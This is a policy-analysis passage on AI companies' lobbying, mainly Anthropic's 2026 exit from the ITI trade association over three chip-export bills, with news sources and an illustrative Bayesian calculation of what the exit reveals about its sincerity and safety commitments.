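OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its public support has often been general. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2025, when a Republican Congress was looking to loosen regulation, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about the risk of falling behind China. But he favoured licensing when the public was anxious and no licensing bill was close to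 passing, and dropped it when the mood changed, as Vormedal and Meckling expect of strategic support. In December 2026 Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI. The MONITOR Act would require the approval that Altman advocated in 2023 and rejected in 2025, so his view of that bill would be more informative than another call for standards.

Google's policy positions give little reason to raise or lower an estimate of its safety commitments, because it has rarely supported a binding rule before the rule was certain. It opposed SB 1047 openly, let associations do most of the arguing on SB 53, and signed the European code with complaints. None of this is evidence that it would neglect safety, and it kept its White House commitments almost as well as Anthropic did. Meta's open resistance at least makes its preferences clear. If Meta endorsed the SAFE AI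 Act, that would be more surprising than the same endorsement from Anthropic, and so stronger evidence that the bill was workable.

The most important clause of the SAFE AI Act for judging Anthropic is the one that would let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. Anthropic has promised to support limits on unsafe releases, but Amodei prefers that the government go through a court or some similar procedure. Anthropic could ask for a right to appeal after the Secretary has blocked a release, which would protect it from an arbitrary official and still keep a dangerous model off the market during the appeal. If it instead asks that models stay available until the government wins in court, it will again be seeking the main provision of its leaked draft.

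## A full assessment of one case: Anthropic's exit from a trade association in 2026

Establishing what Anthropic did is easier than the remaining checks. It left ITI in early September 2026, and resignation is about the strongest form of dissent. In Axios' *Scoop*, an ITI spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic left because the association opposed including three chip-export bills in the annual defence bill.

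### The three bills and ITI's objection

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so legislators try to attach other bills to it. The three bills that Anthropic supported each address a different way China could get advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the versions that congressional negotiators had reached by December.

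The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers, for at least 18 months, from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government allows into China case by case. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting chips in foreign data centres.

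The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, to catch smugglers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. Negotiators replaced its ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

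ITI wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees asking them to remove all three bills. It called an 18-month period in the OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". That March, in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI had argued that if the government required chip tracking, foreign customers would suspect the government of controlling American technology and would buy from someone else. ITI could well be right about those customers even if Anthropic is entirely sincere.

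The bills' prospects have improved greatly since Anthropic left. In November it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the defence package. Congress still had to vote on the package.

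### What Anthropic lost by leaving

ITI's president told a House committee in April that the association represented 80 technology companies (Oxman, 2026). Google and OpenAI compete directly with Anthropic, while Nvidia and Amazon are among Anthropic's major backers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that a former congressional staff member described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of the OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills, so Anthropic was opposing one of its own investors.

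ITI had also helped Anthropic only six months earlier. The Pentagon had moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026) reported that ITI wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 4 March, objecting to using such a label "in response to a procurement dispute".

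Technology groups also asked President Trump to reconsider the label, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). This appeal seems to have been separate from ITI's letter, which was addressed to Hegseth. The groups that wrote to Trump represented Google and Apple, which both belong to ITI, but large companies belong to many associations. ITI certainly objected to the label, but it may not have signed the appeal to Trump.

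Anthropic probably lost less than it appears by leaving an ally of that kind. ITI told Hegseth that the label created uncertainty for companies, which could threaten the military's access to the best products. Other technology companies would have the same reason to object if the government threatened Anthropic again, whether or not Anthropic belonged to ITI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investors were also trying to contain the damage, and they still have money at stake.

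Anthropic did not need to give up its membership to put its disagreement on record. ITI (2025) had said in an earlier letter to officials that it spoke for its members collectively and gave "not the position of any one company". Anthropic could have cited that disclaimer, sent Congress its own letter and remained a member, as many companies do when their associations oppose climate laws.

An insincere company would have lost more than a sincere one by leaving ITI if it secretly disliked export controls, because it would have given up ITI's help and also weakened a group that was opposing those controls. If it liked export controls but planned to neglect its safety commitments, it would have lost exactly what a careful company lost.

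### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic does not make chips and already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so the bills would cost it almost nothing directly. They would, however, make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models. In Kennard's model, a firm usually needs a large lead over its rival to profit from a rule, because the rule raises its own costs too. It needs no such lead if the rule burdens only the rival. In the earlier example's market, a rule that added 0.25 to the rival's unit cost and nothing to Anthropic's would raise Anthropic's profit from 11.1 to about 11.7.

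The company has been open about the competition. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July 2026 it called for tighter export controls and said Chinese developers were quickly closing the gap by unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. AI chips are in short supply (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*), so American developers might also find it easier to buy them if China could not.

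These gains would be modest at first, because China cannot legally buy Blackwell chips now. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its last quarter. The bills would mainly make the limits harder to undo. A president could loosen the rules again, as Trump did in December 2025 when he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25% of the proceeds. The clause on renting chips abroad might affect Chinese developers sooner.

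Goodwill in Congress probably mattered more to Anthropic in September. The Pentagon had tried to blacklist the company, and in June the Commerce Department had temporarily put export controls on its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that officials had imposed the controls without consulting other agencies, though the head of the export-control bureau said consultation was not required. Anthropic therefore needed allies in both parties. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, were both campaigning for the OVERWATCH Act, and the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass supported all three bills.

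Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Some investors may have liked its firm line on China, but others may have worried that it was opposing Nvidia, so the effect on the offering is hard to guess. The bills had support among safety advocates too, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed them in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco). People who already judged Anthropic by its attitude to safety were therefore likely to approve of the exit, which is a reason to discount it somewhat as evidence.

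### How certain the bills looked in September

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass. By September the Senate's managers had put all three bills in their package of amendments, and the White House had given technical help with the drafting. With this much support behind the bills, a company that wanted only to join the winning side might also have backed them.

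But a similar effort, the GAIN AI Act, had failed nine months earlier. It would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Lawmakers kept it out of the defence bill in December 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a massive win for Nvidia. The White House had also opposed the act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Much about the Senate's defence bill was still "in flux" in July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of the Office of Senator Banks, the OVERWATCH Act's main Senate champion.

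The White House's technical help did not amount to support either. Even in November, after the news about Huang, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Reuters that the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard" (carried by The Straits Times). On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

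In September the bills were likely to pass but could still have failed, and ITI's letter was a serious attempt to stop them. Anthropic could not have known that a scandal would weaken the bills' main opponent two months later, so its exit deserves more credit than the same step would have in December.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the remark. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he spoke of "earnest policy debates" about China and promised that Nvidia would comply with whatever the government decided. Even if he had endorsed the bills outright, observers would have learned little, because by then opposing them could have badly harmed Nvidia.

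### Earlier statements and other memberships

Anthropic had supported export controls for at least 18 months when it left ITI. In March 2025 it told the White House to strengthen the controls and named Nvidia's H20 chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It also supported controls in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, its statement on the "diffusion rule", the Biden administration's plan to limit which countries could buy advanced AI chips. It argued that better American chips would give the United States a growing advantage as long as China could not buy them.

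Anthropic kept to this position while the government moved the other way. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration upended a bipartisan consensus that China should not have the most advanced chips. A company that was only following the government's views would have had good reason to go quiet in 2025. Anthropic irritated the administration by speaking up, as did the oil companies that defended the methane rule during its repeal.

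ITI's view also dated back to at least December 2024, when TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA (2024) jointly asked the Biden administration to reconsider its draft controls on AI exports. If Anthropic was already a member of ITI in March 2026, it stayed through the association's campaign against the Chip Security Act and left only in September. It may have been trying to change ITI's position or to keep an ally during the fight with the Pentagon. It may also have tolerated general arguments against the bills but not a letter meant to defeat them.

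The December 2024 letter can also help check whether Anthropic left ITI on principle. Four other associations signed it, including TechNet and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). If Anthropic pays dues to any of them that also fought the 2026 bills, its reason for leaving ITI would apply there too. ExxonMobil raised the same doubt about its motives when it left AXPC over climate policy but stayed in API.

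### Two likelihood ratios

The exit might be evidence for two claims: that Anthropic sincerely favours export controls, whether for profit or principle, and that it will keep its safety commitments. Each claim has its own likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule gives a separate answer for each.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so these numbers are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 companies in Anthropic's position, 300 of which would keep their safety commitments. Of those 300, 80% favour export controls, as do 60% of the other 700, since almost any American AI developer could profit from curbs on Chinese rivals. When their association opposes the export control bills, 20% of the companies that favour controls resign. Another 5% of the companies that don't favour controls also resign, because they want goodwill in Congress.

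| | Would keep commitments | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Favour export controls | 240 | 420 | 660 |
| Favour them and resign | 48 | 84 | 132 |
| Do not favour them but resign | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| All that resign | 51 | 98 | 149 |

For export controls, the likelihood ratio is 4, because 20% of companies that favour controls would resign, compared with 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 companies, 149 would resign, and 132 of those would favour controls. A resignation therefore raises an observer's belief that the company favours controls from 66% to 89%.

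For safety commitments the ratio is only about 1.2, because 17% of the companies that would keep their commitments resign (51 of 300), compared with 14% of those that would not (98 of 700). A resignation therefore raises the observer's belief that a company would keep its commitments from 30% to 34%.

The safety ratio is closer to 1 because, in this example, a resignation is evidence about safety only through what it shows about a company's views on chips. Even if the exit proved that Anthropic favoured export controls, the observer should be only 36% sure that it would keep its safety commitments, since 240 of the 660 companies that favour controls would keep theirs. The chip bills restrict what chipmakers and equipment makers sell, whereas the safety commitments restrict Anthropic itself. SB 53 is a mild law, but an endorsement of it at least concerns rules that Anthropic has to follow.

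Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed assumption | Belief that it favours export controls | Belief that it will keep its commitments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 89% (ratio 4) | 30% → 34% (ratio 1.2) |
| 15% of companies that don't favour controls resign, instead of 5% | 66% → 72% (ratio 1.3) | 30% → 31% (ratio 1.1) |
| 80% of companies favour controls, whether or not they keep their commitments | 80% → 94% (ratio 4) | 30% → 30% (ratio 1) |
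| Of the companies that favour controls and keep their commitments, 30% resign, instead of 20% | 66% → 90% (ratio 4.7) | 30% → 43% (ratio 1.8) |

Someone who thinks Anthropic badly needed allies in Congress should use the row with 15%, where the exit is much weaker evidence for either claim. If commercial advantage alone determines which companies want export controls, both groups want them equally often, and the exit is no evidence about safety, even if it is strong evidence of what Anthropic thinks about chips.

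The last row, the most favourable to Anthropic, assumes that companies that keep their promises are also more willing to make sacrifices for their views on other subjects. That is plausible, but BP's executives left an industry group over climate while neglecting safety at their refineries. And a month after leaving ITI, Anthropic was circulating a draft AI bill that left safety advocates "viscerally angry", in a phrase Stanciuc quotes. A rise to 43% therefore seems too generous.

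### The sincere reading and the strategic one

On the sincere reading, Anthropic had argued for export controls for a year and a half under a government that was relaxing them. ITI, its own trade association, then tried to defeat the most important export-control bills. Anthropic could have stated its disagreement and stayed. Instead, it resigned from a group that had recently defended it, while its opponents still had a good chance of winning, and it got no concession in return. China's foreign ministry soon criticised Amodei for urging the United States to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had no Chinese customers and so had little to lose from that.

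The strategic reading starts from Anthropic's troubles with the government. ITI had already written the letter that Anthropic needed most, and ITI's members had their own reasons to object if the Pentagon tried again. By September, ITI membership mattered less to Anthropic than the approval of the legislators behind three popular bills. Leaving let Anthropic appear in the news as putting national security ahead of its industry, two months before it sold shares to the public. The bills would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors at other companies' expense.

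Critics had already accused Anthropic of using security arguments to remove cheaper competitors. In July Amodei denied that the company had lobbied for a ban on open-weight models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). The three bills give little support to the broad accusation, because they restrict chips and equipment and would not restrict American open-weight developers. They are consistent with a narrower accusation, that Anthropic wants to slow Chinese rivals, which Anthropic itself says it wants to do.

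The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the strategic reading explains why Anthropic would genuinely want the bills to pass and why it chose to show its support by leaving publicly. Its support would be strategic only if it would privately have been content to see the bills fail, and little in its record suggests that. Anthropic very probably does favour export controls, but it is much less clear whether its main motive is profit or fear of what China's government would do with advanced AI.

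### Evidence that would decide between them

ITI's internal correspondence would help most in explaining why Anthropic left when it did. If Anthropic objected in committee in March to the campaign against the Chip Security Act and warned that it might leave, the exit was the end of a long argument. If it raised no objection until September, a desire for goodwill becomes a better explanation. Other members could confirm either account, and Google and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, so they have no reason to make it look good.

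A full list of Anthropic's memberships, with what it pays each association, would show whether it applied the same standard elsewhere. Its behaviour after the defence bill is settled would show whether it kept to that standard. If Anthropic quietly rejoins ITI in 2027 while the association's position is unchanged, it will have given up only a few months of membership.

To tell whether Anthropic supports export controls out of principle or for profit, an observer needs a control that would cost the company money. The Commerce Department imposed one in June when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's private letters to the department from those weeks would show whether it objected only to how officials had made the decision or argued that powerful models should be free of such controls altogether. The second argument would be hard to reconcile with its support for strict limits on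 other companies' chips.

The best test of Anthropic's safety commitments would come if the bills passed and slowed Chinese developers. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it would not stop alone while competitors raced ahead, and that excuse would then be weaker, at least for competitors in China. Anthropic could say now how it would use the extra time, for instance which tests it would lengthen or which safeguards it would finish before its next release. Outside reviews such as METR's could then help observers check whether it did.
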